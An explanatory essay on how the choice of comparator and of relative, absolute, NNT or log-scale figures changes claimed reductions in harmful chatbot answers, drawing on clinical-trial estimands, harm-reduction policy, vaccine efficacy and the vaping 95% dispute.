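# Choosing comparison baselines when reporting how much a safety measure reduces harm

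## What a claimed reduction compares

Developers of AI systems usually report the effect of a safety measure, such as a new filter or another round of training, as a percentage reduction in how often the system gives harmful answers. Such a measure is a mitigation, a term that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses for measures that make harm less likely or less severe. The term excludes ways of handling a risk that don't themselves reduce harm, such as transferring the risk to someone else. A percentage reduction compares how often the harm occurs with the mitigation to how often it occurs under some other condition, called the comparator. A different comparator can give a different percentage even if the mitigated system stays the same.

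An output filter is a program that screens a chatbot's answers before the user sees them. The claim that such a filter cuts harmful answers by 75% has six parts but states only two, the mitigation (the filter) and the outcome (a harmful answer). The comparator might be the same chatbot with the filter switched off. The cases are the prompts that the evaluators sent. The judge of which answers count as harmful might be a human reader or a second AI model. The conditions of exposure are how many attempts each user gets, how long the conversations run and how hard anyone is trying to get round the filter.

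Drug regulators faced the same problem. ICH, the international body that harmonises the rules for testing medicines, calls the complete specification an estimand in its guideline *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). An estimand is the exact quantity that a comparison is meant to estimate. To define one, a trial's planners state the treatment and its alternative, the population of patients, the variable they will record for each patient, and the summary across patients, such as a difference between two rates. Under the guideline, they should do this before anyone chooses a method of analysis. Otherwise, they end up choosing the question to fit whatever data are easy to collect.

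### A worked example

Suppose evaluators send the same 1,000 prompts to a chatbot twice, once without its filter and once with it, and a judge marks every answer as harmful or not. Trial statisticians call each side of such a comparison an arm.

| Arm | Prompts | Harmful answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter (comparator) | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| With the filter | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

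Call the rate under the comparator the baseline rate, *b*, and the rate with the filter the mitigated rate, *m*. Then:

- Risk ratio = *m* / *b* = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25
- Relative reduction = (*b* − *m*) / *b* = 1 − risk ratio = 0.06 / 0.08 = 75%
- Absolute reduction = *b* − *m* = 8% − 2% = 6 percentage points

Kent, Rothwell and colleagues (2010) give the same formulas for the two reductions in *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials*, with "control event rate" for *b* and "experimental event rate" for *m*. The filtered chatbot gives harmful answers a quarter as often as the unfiltered one, or 60 fewer for every 1,000 prompts. A fall from 800 to 200 per 1,000, or from 8 to 2, would also be a 75% reduction, so the relative and absolute figures can leave very different impressions.

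The table counts single prompts, but real users do not always stop at a refusal. Suppose each prompt opens a conversation with a different user. The filter blocks 60 of the 80 harmful answers, half of those 60 users rephrase and get what they wanted, and nobody else tries twice. Now 50 of the 1,000 conversations end with a harmful answer, and the relative reduction is (80 − 50) / 80, or 37.5%. This figure and the 75% for single prompts are both correct, but they belong to different estimands. ICH would call the rephrasing an intercurrent event, which is an event after the start of treatment that affects what the measurements mean, such as a patient taking an extra drug. Planners have to choose, and report, whether they count the final outcome regardless of such events, which gives 37.5% here, or only what happened up to the event, which gives 75%.

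The size of a claimed reduction depends on the comparator. Suppose a chatbot with a safety filter gives 20 harmful answers per 1,000 prompts. The reduction is 75% compared with the unfiltered chatbot, which gives 80, but 20% compared with last year's version, which had an older filter and gave 25. It is 95% compared with a copy of the model without any safety training, which gives 400. There is no reduction compared with a rival product that gives 10, because the filtered chatbot's rate is twice as high. A developer could truthfully report any of the three reductions, so "reduces harm by 75%" has no definite meaning unless the comparator is named.

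### Two senses of "baseline"

People use "baseline" both for the comparator, as in "the baseline was the unfiltered model", and for the rate that evaluators observe under it, as in "the baseline was 8%". One can change without the other. If the evaluators switch to harder prompts and the unfiltered chatbot now gives 300 harmful answers, the baseline rate rises from 8% to 30% even though the comparator is the same. A reader who learns only that "the baseline went up" cannot tell whether the developer chose a worse model for comparison or the testers used harder prompts on the same one.

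In their glossary, Kent and colleagues distinguish baseline risk, which is the risk in the absence of the therapy, from the rate in a trial's control group, which is the best estimate of that risk. The 80 in 1,000 is also an estimate. Another thousand prompts of the same sort might well produce 70 or 90, which would slightly change the relative reduction.

### Hazard, exposure and residual risk

A rate needs a unit. The 8% in the example is a share of prompts, not of users or days. The hazard is the chance of a harmful outcome per exposure, such as a message, an attempt, or a mile driven. The filter lowers it from 0.08 to 0.02 per prompt. Safety engineers use the same word for a thing rather than a number. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft product standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, so an exposed blade would count as one.

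The guide defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and counts exposure as part of the probability. A hazard per prompt leaves exposure out. If users send the chatbot a million such prompts a month, the filter cuts harmful answers from 80,000 a month to 20,000. If the safer chatbot then attracts four times as many of these prompts, harmful answers return to 80,000 a month, though the developer can still truthfully report a 75% reduction per prompt.

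Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation. In the example, it includes both the harmful answers to 2% of prompts and the severity of those answers. The count of 20 doesn't measure severity, and the filter may have caught the mild cases and missed the worst.

For some decisions, the residual risk matters more than the reduction. Ziosi and colleagues describe the standard procedure as a loop in which an organisation compares the risk with criteria it set beforehand, mitigates the risk if it is unacceptable, and assesses it again. The organisation releases the product once the residual risk is acceptable. Whether a 75% reduction is enough depends on how high the risk was to begin with.

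### Harm reduction in public health

The accepted meaning of "harm reduction" in public health is narrower than the phrase suggests. The International Harm Reduction Association's *What is Harm Reduction?* (2010) applies the term to policies, programmes and practices that aim primarily to reduce the adverse consequences of drug use "without necessarily reducing drug consumption". The focus is on people who continue to use drugs. The association includes abstinence at the far end of a hierarchy of goals, as desirable but difficult to achieve.

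Needle exchange is the familiar example of a measure that reduces harm without stopping the behavior behind it. People continue to inject, but with clean needles, so fewer of them catch HIV. *Harm Reduction as an Alcohol-Prevention Strategy* (Single, 1996) gives the more everyday example of pub glasses that break into fine particles instead of sharp pieces. The glasses aren't expected to stop fights, only to reduce the damage they do.

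*Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998) sets this approach beside two others. One can discourage people from a risky behaviour altogether (prevalence reduction), get them to do it less (quantity reduction), or make it less harmful when they do it (harm reduction). The same division appears as a formula in National Academies Press' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter on tobacco policy that takes it from the drug-policy researchers MacCoun and Reuter:

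Total harm = harmfulness per use × intensity per user × prevalence of use

Harmfulness per use is close to the hazard, with severity folded in. The other two factors make up exposure.

The natural comparator for a harm-reduction measure is the same activity without the measure, rather than abstention, because the activity continues. People who never inject run no risk from shared needles, so a comparison with them would make every needle exchange look like a failure and wouldn't help anyone decide whether to open one. Similarly, the chapter cites an estimate from the US road-safety agency that wearing a seat belt roughly halves a front-seat occupant's risk of moderate to fatal injury, compared with the same occupant riding without one.

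Clinical trials also make this kind of comparison. *Harm-reduction Approaches for Alcohol Use* (Collins and Clifasefi, 2026) describes a three-month randomised trial among homeless people with alcohol use disorder, in which the control group received services as usual. Those who received harm-reduction treatment showed greater reductions in peak drinking and alcohol-related harm than the control group did, although the treatment did not suggest abstinence as a goal.

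Choosing a comparator is harder when the measure changes how many people take part. A less dangerous version of an activity can draw in beginners, keep people from quitting, or bring back some who had quit. According to the chapter, light and filter cigarettes led more people to smoke, and to smoke more each day on average. For a smoker who would otherwise have quit, the right comparator is quitting. Peltzman argued in 1975 that riskier driving more than cancelled the benefit of safer cars, but the later research the chapter reviews generally found that injuries and deaths still fell even though people sped more. It is usually impossible to know in advance whether changes in behavior will outweigh a measure's benefit.

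Much of this applies to AI. People keep using a chatbot after its developer adds a filter, so the natural baseline is the same chatbot without the filter rather than a world without chatbots. Closing a service to some group of users would be prevalence reduction, capping daily messages would be quantity reduction, and adding a filter or a safer style of answer is harm reduction in roughly the strict sense.

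The analogy is limited because harm reduction is also a movement, with roots among people who use drugs and a commitment to their rights. A content filter has no such roots or commitments. Collins and Clifasefi already complain of "conceptual stretching" within their own field. They reserve "big HR" for approaches that target harm directly and use "little hr" for treatments that lower harm through abstinence or lighter drinking.

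Public health comparisons assume continued use because many people cannot or will not stop. A developer that has not yet released a model can still decide against releasing it, so the comparison should include that option.

### What would have happened otherwise?

Every comparator is used to estimate what would have happened without the mitigation. ICH asks how patients' outcomes compare with those the same patients would have had under no treatment or a different one. Nobody can observe both outcomes in one patient at one time, so trials randomise patients and use the control group to estimate the outcome they can't observe.

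Comparing two versions of a chatbot is easier in the laboratory than in deployment. Evaluators can send the same prompt to both versions, and send it repeatedly to average out the randomness in the answers. In deployment, a real user uses only one version, and a refusal affects what the user does next, such as giving up, rephrasing, or trying another product.

The right comparison depends on who is making which decision. An engineer deciding whether to keep the filter needs to know how many harmful answers the same chatbot would give the same users with the filter off and its other safeguards still running. The worked example gives that figure almost directly. Switching the filter off would add 60 harmful answers per 1,000 prompts, which the engineer can weigh against the filter's running cost and the harmless answers it blocks by mistake.

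The same 75% is nearly useless for deciding whether to release the model at all. The developer never meant to release the unfiltered version, so the gap between the two versions does not measure what release would change. If the model stays unreleased, some people who would have used it will use a rival model or a search engine instead, and some will drop the project. The marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the model released and the risk in that situation. Ziosi and colleagues describe one framework for estimating AI risk that breaks an attack scenario into a sequence of events and sets a non-AI baseline for the scenario. Researchers have applied the framework to nine models of cybersecurity risk.

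A school choosing between two chatbots has no reason to care how either would behave without its filter. Suppose that, on the same prompts and with the same judge, product A's filter cuts its rate of harmful answers from 8% to 2%, and product B's filter cuts its rate from 2% to 1%. A's maker can advertise a 75% reduction and B's maker only 50%. The school should still buy B if harmful answers are its main concern and the two products' failures are about equally severe.

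Naming the comparator is not always enough, because a short name can refer to two different hypotheticals. ICH warns about the phrase "if the patient does not take additional medication", which could describe a patient who cannot get the drug or one who does not need it. "Without the filter" is similarly ambiguous. It may mean that someone turns the filter off and changes nothing else, which is what the evaluators tested. It may also mean that the developer never built a filter. In that case, the developer might have trained the model more heavily to refuse harmful requests, and the unfiltered chatbot would perhaps have given far fewer than 80 harmful answers.

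## Relative and absolute reductions

Two people who agree on the comparator, the prompts and the judge can still disagree about which of two mitigations works better if one looks at relative reductions and the other at absolute ones. Suppose a developer runs two chatbots. Extra safety training cuts harmful answers from 40% of prompts to 20% on the first, and an output filter cuts them from 2% to 0.2% on the second.

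| Mitigation | Before | After | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Uses per prevented failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | 40% | 20% | 50% | 20 points | 5 |
| Output filter | 2% | 0.2% | 90% | 1.8 points | about 56 |

The filter achieves the larger relative reduction and the training the larger absolute reduction, and both rankings are correct. Over 1,000 prompts to each chatbot, the training prevents 200 harmful answers and the filter prevents 18. If both chatbots get the same traffic and the developer can afford only one safety measure, it should choose the training.

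Now suppose the developer wants to copy one of the two mitigations to a third chatbot, which gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts. If each mitigation removes the same share of failures there as it did before, the training would leave a rate of 5% and the filter a rate of 1%. For this decision the filter is better, and the relative figures are the ones to use. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that each mitigation removes the same share of failures on the new chatbot.

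### Uses per prevented failure

The last column of the table is what doctors call the number needed to treat, or NNT. It is the average number of patients a doctor has to treat to prevent one bad outcome. It equals one divided by the absolute reduction, which gives 1 / 0.20 = 5 for the training and 1 / 0.018 ≈ 56 for the filter. The Cochrane review *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* gives the example of an osteoporosis drug that lowers the three-year risk of a hip fracture from 10% to 5%. Twenty patients have to take the drug for three years to prevent one fracture.

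Running the mitigation on one use of a chatbot is the equivalent of treating one patient. The filter has to screen about 56 answers to stop one harmful one, which makes its side effects easy to weigh. If it also blocks one in 50 harmless answers, it blocks roughly one harmless answer for every harmful one it stops. Readers can't calculate that ratio from "90% fewer harmful answers" alone.

An NNT needs a unit, because 56 prompts are different from 56 users. In medicine it also needs a period, because treating 20 patients for three years is different from treating them for one. An NNT is also an average, so it can hide large differences between people. Kent and colleagues imagine a treatment that cuts everyone's risk by 25%. The NNT is 50 for the whole trial, but 20 for the high-risk patients and 100 for the typical patient. A chatbot's users probably differ in risk at least as much, since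 most never ask for anything dangerous.

The NNT is also a net figure. If retraining a model fixes 25 answers in every 100 and spoils five that used to be fine, the NNT is 5, the same as if it had fixed 20 and spoiled none.

### Safe rates and unsafe rates

A developer can describe the filter's effect by the share of safe answers instead of the share of harmful ones. The filter makes 18 more answers in every 1,000 safe. This raises the safe share from 98% to 99.8%, a relative increase of under 2%, and cuts the harmful share from 2% to 0.2%, a relative reduction of 90%.

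Switching from the share of harmful answers to the share of safe ones can even reverse a ranking. The filter had the larger relative reduction in harmful answers, but the training has a much larger relative rise in safe answers, 33% (from 60% to 80%). The absolute change avoids this problem because its size is the same for either share, 20 points for the training and 1.8 for the filter.

The Prescriber Insights trade newsletter item *Lots of drug study results are being disseminated with a favorable spin* reports that physicians are more likely to prescribe the cholesterol drug simvastatin when told that it reduces mortality by 30% than when told that it improves survival from 88.5% to 91.8%. Those survival figures mean that deaths fall from 11.5% to 8.2%, a relative reduction of 29%, while the relative increase in survival is less than 4%.

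*Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (I.M. Matters, 2011) reports the same pattern in a survey of doctors and recently hospitalised patients in Geneva. A treatment looked weakest to them when the researchers described it by absolute survival and strongest when they described it by the relative reduction in mortality. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better* nevertheless proposes that doctors talk about the probability that the event does not occur, partly because the word "risk" may worry patients.

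### Factors of ten

When failures are rare, percentages of either kind become hard to read. Relative reductions of 99% and 99.9% look nearly the same, but the first leaves ten times as many failures as the second. Safe rates of 99.9% and 99.99% look closer still. Counting factors of ten avoids this:

Factors of ten = log₁₀(baseline rate / mitigated rate)

A 90% reduction cuts the rate by one factor of ten, a 99% reduction by two, and a 99.9% reduction by three. The filter achieves one factor of ten, and the training, which only halves the rate, achieves about 0.3.

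Measuring reductions in factors of ten suits rates near zero because the number of incidents is proportional to the rate. Over a million uses, cutting the rate from one failure in 1,000 to one in 10,000 reduces incidents from 1,000 to 100. Factors of ten also add up across layers of defence. If one filter stops nine in ten harmful answers and a second stops nine in ten of those that remain, together they reduce harmful answers by two factors of ten. This holds only if the second filter works as well on the remaining answers as on fresh cases, and the remaining ones are usually harder to catch.

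Counting factors of ten is still a relative measure, so it leaves out the baseline. A fall from 40% to 4% and a fall from 4 in a million to 4 in 10 million both count as one factor of ten.

### What readers do with each format

Bucher, Weinbacher and Gyr (1994), in *Influence of method of reporting study results on decision of physicians*, tested whether doctors judge a drug differently when only the format of the result changes. They used results from the Helsinki Heart Study, a trial that gave about 4,000 middle-aged men with high cholesterol either a drug or a placebo. They sent questionnaires to 802 Swiss primary care doctors, without naming the trial, and 558 replied. Half the doctors, chosen at random, read that the drug cut heart attacks by 34%, and the other half read that it prevented 14 heart attacks per 1,000 patients over five years. Both groups also read that doctors had to treat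 71 patients for five years to prevent one heart attack, which the questionnaire presented as a result from another trial.

The doctors rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from −5 to 5. Their ratings were 0.45 points lower on average for the absolute figure than for the relative one, and 1.39 points lower for the NNT. They were also less inclined to prescribe the drug, by 0.54 and 0.92 points respectively on a seven-point scale. The two groups were almost equally inclined to prescribe when they read the same NNT, so the gap probably came from the format rather than a difference between the groups.

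In *Measured enthusiasm*, an earlier survey that used the same trial, Naylor, Chen and Strauss questioned 100 clinicians at Toronto teaching hospitals. Switching from relative to absolute figures changed no rating by more than 0.6 points on an 11-point scale, but the NNT lowered ratings by 2.3 points compared with the relative figure and 1.8 compared with the absolute one.

Half a point out of eleven is a small effect, but the effect on the public's choices looks larger. Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, ran an online trial in which 2,978 people imagined that a doctor had offered them statins, a class of cholesterol drugs. The pills cut the ten-year risk of heart disease by 30% from a baseline of 6%, an absolute reduction of 1.8 percentage points, the same as the filter's. Each participant saw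 the benefit in one of six formats. Of those who saw the relative reduction, 74% chose the pills, compared with 51% to 56% in the five groups that saw absolute formats.

Before showing the benefit, the researchers asked participants how much they would mind getting heart disease, paying for the pills and taking one every day. The relative format raised uptake by about 20 points both among people who cared a lot about avoiding heart disease and among those who cared less. So it did not simply help the people who cared most to recognise a drug they wanted. However, the participants were volunteers making a hypothetical choice, and 63% had at least 17 years of education.

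The Cochrane review pooled 35 such studies. It measured differences in standard deviations, which reflect how much people's answers varied. Compared with absolute reductions, relative reductions were more persuasive by 0.66 standard deviations and seemed larger by 0.41, but people understood the two about equally well. They understood the NNT least well. This complicates Bucher and colleagues' preferred explanation, that the NNT tempers doctors' enthusiasm because it is more concrete. Some doctors may have rated the drug lower because they found the number confusing.

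No study in the review measured what people went on to do, and none involved policy makers. *The effects of information framing on the practices of physicians* also found no study of actual clinical practice. It found that other considerations, such as cost, clinical experience and the risk of causing harm, could weaken or cancel the framing effect. So it is unclear how much reading "90%" would mislead a regulator, but the case for giving both figures doesn't depend on the amount. In the Geneva survey, according to I.M. Matters, people made the most accurate decisions when they saw absolute mortality, absolute survival and the relative reduction together.

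Mixing relative and absolute figures in one claim is worse than using either alone. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* (Brown and de Barra, 2023) calls it mismatched reporting when a communicator gives benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute ones. Its example is a US task force on bowel cancer screening, which reported that the procedure reduced the risk of death by 59% and that it perforated the bowel in about 1 in 1,000 to 10,000 examinations. A chatbot equivalent would be "90% fewer harmful answers, and only 2% of harmless ones blocked". In absolute terms, that is 18 harmful answers stopped and about 20 harmless ones blocked per 1,000.

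Relative figures can also exaggerate dangers. In 1995, people in the UK were warned that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of life-threatening blood clots by 100%. The risk had risen from 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Zacher, Berger-Höger and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool*, write that fear, withdrawal of the pill and a rise in abortions followed.

### Do relative reductions carry over?

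Relative figures mislead easily, but people still use them, mainly because they tend to vary less from one setting to another. Alonso-Coello, Carrasco-Labra and colleagues (2013), in *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*, cite evidence that relative effects are, on average, more consistent across medical studies than absolute effects are. Absolute reductions almost always vary between studies because differences in how sick the patients are, or how long researchers follow them, change the baseline rate.

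The recommended way to estimate an absolute reduction is to multiply the relative reduction found in trials by the baseline rate in the population of interest. In *Understanding and communicating epidemiological measures of risk and benefit*, de Moel-Mandel (2022) gives the example of a treatment that cuts risk by 40%. It prevents 0.8 cases per 100 people at a baseline of 2%, 8 at 20%, and 16 at 40%. According to Zacher and colleagues, statins behave roughly like this, with a relative reduction in heart attacks that stays near 20% across different risk factors among people without existing heart disease. *Relative risk reduction is not enough* urges heart and kidney trials to report absolute reductions and NNTs routinely, but it also calls relative reductions "the most generalizable measure" for guidelines that cover whole populations.

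Even if relative reductions are stable on average, AI mitigations could be exceptions. A relative reduction stays constant if the mitigation stops the same share of every kind of failure. Suppose a filter catches crude requests but misses disguised ones. Without the filter, a chatbot on one site gives 80 harmful answers per 1,000 prompts, 60 to crude requests and 20 to disguised ones. The filter prevents the 60, a 75% reduction. On another site the chatbot also gives 80 harmful answers per 1,000 prompts without the filter, but only 20 are to crude requests, so the same filter achieves a 25% reduction. The baseline rate is the same on both sites, so adjusting for it would not reveal the problem.

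A relative change also can't always carry over to another group, because a rate cannot exceed 100%. A change that doubles the failure rate from 2% to 4%, for example, cannot double a rate of 60%. If attackers can retry until they succeed, the failure rates with and without the safety measure may both approach 100%, leaving almost no relative or absolute reduction. A developer who wants to apply a relative reduction to a new group of users should therefore first measure it in at least two groups, preferably ones that fail in different ways.

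### The dispute over vaccine efficacy

The first trials of COVID-19 vaccines set off a public argument about whether to report relative or absolute reductions. Vaccine efficacy, the relative reduction in infections compared with a placebo, was 95% for the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine and 67% for the AstraZeneca–Oxford vaccine. AstraZeneca's vaccine had the larger absolute reduction, at 1.3 percentage points compared with 0.84 for Pfizer's, according to de Moel-Mandel.

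Brown (2022), in *Relative risk reduction*, argues that trials should stop reporting relative reductions. A ratio of two risks has no units, so it is the same whether a drug cuts deaths from 2 to 1 in 100 or from 2 to 1 in 1,000, even though the first benefit is ten times as large. He also says that people take "95% efficacy" to mean that the vaccine will protect 95% of those who get it, and that people deciding whether to be vaccinated needed the absolute figure. He does not count the ratio's consistency as a merit, because he thinks a figure that stays the same while the benefit to patients changes a hundredfold is uninformative.

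Others reply that the absolute reduction depends as much on the epidemic as on the vaccine. Dividing each trial's absolute reduction by its relative reduction gives placebo-group infection rates of about 1.9% for AstraZeneca (1.3 / 0.67) and 0.9% for Pfizer (0.84 / 0.95), so AstraZeneca's volunteers faced about twice the risk. Among people with the same 2% risk, Pfizer's vaccine would prevent 1.9 infections per 100 people and AstraZeneca's 1.3.

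The length of follow-up affects the absolute reduction in the same way. If the Pfizer trial had run four times as long, with infections occurring at the same pace and the vaccine remaining as protective, about 3.5% of the placebo group would have caught the virus. The absolute reduction would have risen to about 3.4 percentage points with no change in the vaccine.

Brown is right that people deciding about a vaccine need to know their own risk with and without it. But the small absolute reductions can't support his claim that the vaccines have "very low efficacy". By his own numbers, 0.75% of the Pfizer placebo group became infected, so even a perfect vaccine could have reduced the rate by only 0.75 percentage points. The trial's absolute reduction also doesn't show how much an individual would benefit, since someone in a city with a large outbreak faces a far higher risk than the volunteers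 did over the trial period. Estimating that person's benefit requires multiplying the relative reduction, which Brown wants to abolish, by the local risk.

A test of a chatbot's filter on a quiet week of ordinary traffic will show a tiny absolute reduction in harm because hardly anyone asked for anything harmful.

### From rates to total harm

The number of prompts can reverse the ranking again. If the safety-trained chatbot receives 100,000 prompts a month and the filtered one receives 10 million, the training prevents 20,000 harmful answers a month and the filter prevents 180,000, even though the training prevents far more per prompt.

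A small reduction in each person's risk can prevent many cases across a large population. De Moel-Mandel discusses a review that linked eating a lot of fruit and vegetables to a 49% lower risk of colorectal cancer. With a baseline risk of about 2%, that is roughly one case fewer per 100 people, and few would change their diet for it. If the diet is the cause, though, it could prevent about 680,000 cases a year worldwide. Totals can also mislead. Brown and de Barra cite a British health website whose only figure for the benefit of breast screening is that it saves around 1,300 lives a year. That figure is of little use to a woman deciding whether to attend unless she knows how many women attend.

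The total number of harmful answers can rise even when the failure rate falls, if use grows enough. If a chatbot's failure rate falls by 90% while its use grows twelvefold, it gives 1.2 times as many harmful answers as before (0.1 × 12). After a 90% reduction in the rate, the total rises only if use grows more than tenfold, but popular products do grow that fast.

This does not show that the mitigation failed. If use would have grown twelvefold anyway, harmful answers would also have grown twelvefold without the mitigation. But if people came because the chatbot had become safer, the mitigation caused some of the growth.

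Researchers can also account for severity by weighting each kind of failure and adding up the weighted counts. Suppose that 76 of 80 harmful answers are mild and have a weight of 1, while the other 4 are severe and have a weight of 50. The weighted total is 76 + 200 = 276. A filter that stops 60 of the mild answers and none of the severe ones lowers this total to 16 + 200 = 216, so the count falls by 75% but the weighted harm falls by 22%. If the filter instead stopped all 4 severe answers and 56 of the mild ones, the count would still fall by 75%, but the weighted harm would fall by 93%.

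The weights are judgements, and someone who thinks a severe answer is 500 times as bad as a mild one will get a different result. Publishing the counts for each level of severity is safer, because readers can then apply their own weights. The Helsinki figures show why the levels should stay separate. Heart attacks fell by 34%, but readers can't tell from that figure what happened to deaths. Fatal heart attacks fell by only 1 per 1,000 patients and total deaths rose by 1.2 per 1,000, though neither change was statistically significant.

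### Ratios from a handful of events

Safety evaluations often end with very few failures on either side. Suppose a chatbot gives 3 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts without a filter and 1 harmful answer to 1,000 with it. The relative reduction is 67%. To see how far chance alone might have moved that figure, one can compute an approximate 95% interval, a range built so that it would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. The usual method works on the logarithm of the risk ratio:

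- Risk ratio = 1 / 3 ≈ 0.33, and its natural logarithm is −1.10
- Standard error = √(1/1 − 1/1,000 + 1/3 − 1/1,000) ≈ 1.15
- Interval for the logarithm = −1.10 ± 1.96 × 1.15, or −3.36 to 1.16
- Interval for the risk ratio = 0.035 to 3.2

The data are compatible with the filter reducing the rate of harmful answers by 97%, and also with it more than tripling that rate. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small counts of harmful answers, 1 and 3, rather than from the 1,000 prompts in each sample. If harmful answers fell from 80 to 20, the same method would give a reduction of between 60% and 85%. If they fell from 30 to 10 in samples of 10,000 prompts each, it would give a reduction of between 32% and 84%, which at least rules out an increase.

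With 3 failures in 1,000 without the filter and 1 in 1,000 with it, the absolute reduction is 0.2 percentage points, with an approximate interval from 0.2 points worse to 0.6 points better. An evaluator can be fairly confident that the filter changes the failure rate on these prompts by less than one point, while having almost no idea what percentage of failures it stops. The NNT is 500, but it has no upper limit because the interval for the absolute reduction includes zero.

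If the filtered chatbot had given no harmful answers, the relative reduction would be 100%, the number of factors of ten would be infinite, and the formula above would divide by zero. A common rule of thumb for this case is that after *n* trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 / *n*. For 1,000 prompts that is 0.3%, the same rate the evaluators saw without the filter. To support a claim that failures happen less than once in 10,000 prompts, they would need about 30,000 independent prompts without a failure. Writing 30 variations on each of 1,000 prompts would not meet this requirement, because the variations would not be independent.

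Readers may not welcome confidence intervals. Bucher and colleagues included them in the first draft of their questionnaire, but most of the hospital residents who tested it were unfamiliar with them, so the final version stated only whether each result was significant.

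## The control condition

A control condition is what the comparison group gets instead of the mitigation. ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000) sorts the options for drug trials into five types. Patients in the control group may get no treatment, a placebo, a different dose of the same drug, or another drug that already works, which ICH calls an active control. In these four designs, researchers draw both groups from the same population and treat them over the same period. In the fifth, an external control, researchers compare their patients with people outside the trial, often patients treated years earlier. The European Medicines Agency still lists the guideline as current on its page *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*.

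The comparators that AI developers use fit these types fairly well:

| Comparator | Example for an output filter | Question it answers | Nearest ICH type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | The same chatbot with the filter off | What does the filter change in total? | No treatment |
| Sham control | A program that blocks as many answers, at random | Does it matter which answers the filter blocks? | Placebo |
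| Previous version | Last year's chatbot with last year's filter | Are users safer after the upgrade? | Active control, or external if the scores are old |
| Current practice | The filter that customers run now | Should customers switch? | Active control |
| Best available alternative | The strongest rival method at the same cost | Is this the method to choose? | Active control |

A sham control keeps a mitigation's incidental effects and removes only the part thought to reduce harm. Suppose a filter blocks 60 of a chatbot's 80 harmful answers per 1,000, along with 18 harmless ones. A sham control that blocked 78 answers per 1,000 at random would stop about 6 of the harmful ones, so nearly all of the filter's effect comes from distinguishing harmful answers from harmless ones. This would be much less clear for a filter that blocked half of all answers.

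Current practice can be much worse than the best available alternative. If most customers run a crude keyword filter, a new filter that beats it is worth buying, but it may still be worse than a little-known method that costs the same.

According to ICH, a placebo trial can measure the absolute size of a treatment's effect but can't show which of two treatments is better, while a trial against an active drug can do only the second. A three-arm trial, with both a placebo and an active control, can do both. Evaluators can easily copy this design by sending the same prompts to the chatbot with no filter, with the old filter and with the new one.

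### Fair comparisons

A filter blocks any answer that scores above its threshold. A stricter threshold catches more harmful answers but also more harmless ones, so anyone can make a rival's filter look weak by setting it loosely, just as researchers can make a new drug look better by giving the old one at too low a dose. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by setting the thresholds of the two filter designs they compared so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

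Two treatments can also look equally good because the trial could not have told them apart. ICH calls the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective one assay sensitivity. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a safety test that has lost this ability. Recent models score almost perfectly on its standard set of requests for forbidden content, so it no longer shows small changes in safety, and OpenAI built a harder set to replace it. A developer who claims that a cheaper filter is as safe as the old one should therefore test the unfiltered chatbot too, because if it also scores almost perfectly, even a useless filter would have passed the test.

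A claim of equal safety needs a margin, the loss of protection the test has to rule out. For drug trials, ICH says the margin can't exceed the smallest effect the old drug reliably has compared with a placebo. If the old filter reliably prevents at least 40 harmful answers per 1,000, a margin of 50 could let through a new filter that does nothing. In practice the margin should be well below 40, so that the new filter keeps most of the old one's effect.

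Old test results make a poor baseline. ICH reports that untreated patients from earlier records tend to do worse than the control group in a randomised trial, possibly because trials admit healthier people. Trials with external controls therefore tend to overestimate how well a treatment works. AI developers run a similar risk when they compare a new model's score with its predecessor's score at launch, because the prompts, the judge or the predecessor itself may have changed. OpenAI used the latest versions of its older models for the GPT-5 comparisons and warns that their scores may differ slightly from those at launch. Unlike doctors, developers can usually run the old version again.

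Readers can't use percentage reductions to rank new models that were compared with different predecessors, just as the school couldn't use them to rank the two chatbots it was choosing between. OpenAI reports that the fast version of GPT-5 has a factual error rate 26% lower than GPT-4o's, and that the slower "thinking" version's rate is 65% lower than that of o3, an earlier reasoning model. Those figures don't show which version of GPT-5 makes fewer errors.

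### Vaping compared with smoking and with abstaining

The best-known dispute over a comparator concerns the claim that vaping is 95% less harmful than smoking. For *Estimating the Harms of Nicotine-Containing Products Using the MCDA Approach*, Nutt, Phillips and colleagues (2014) asked a panel of experts to score 12 nicotine products on 14 kinds of harm. MCDA, or multi-criteria decision analysis, weights such scores and adds them up. On a scale that put cigarettes at 100, e-cigarettes scored about 4. Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, adopted the figure of around 95% in a 2015 review, and it spread from there.

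A *Lancet* editorial soon objected that the panel had itself acknowledged lacking hard evidence on most of the harms of most of the products. It also raised conflicts of interest among the paper's authors. *Invalidity of an Oft-Cited Estimate of the Relative Harms of Electronic Cigarettes* (Eissenberg, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2020) added that both the devices and the evidence had changed since the panel met in 2013.

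McNeill and Hajek, who co-wrote the Public Health England review, replied that their figure was not based on the panel alone. They wrote that the harmful constituents of cigarette smoke are either absent from e-cigarette vapour or mostly present at levels far below 5% of those in smoke. That makes a large reduction in harm plausible, but it can't establish the 95% figure, because disease does not necessarily fall in proportion to exposure.

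The 95% figure applies only to people who would otherwise smoke. If it is right, and smoking causes 100 units of harm, then vaping causes 5 and abstaining causes 0. A smoker who switches avoids 95 units. A teenager who would otherwise have used nothing takes on 5, and so does a smoker who would otherwise have quit. The teenager's increase can't be expressed as a percentage because the baseline is zero.

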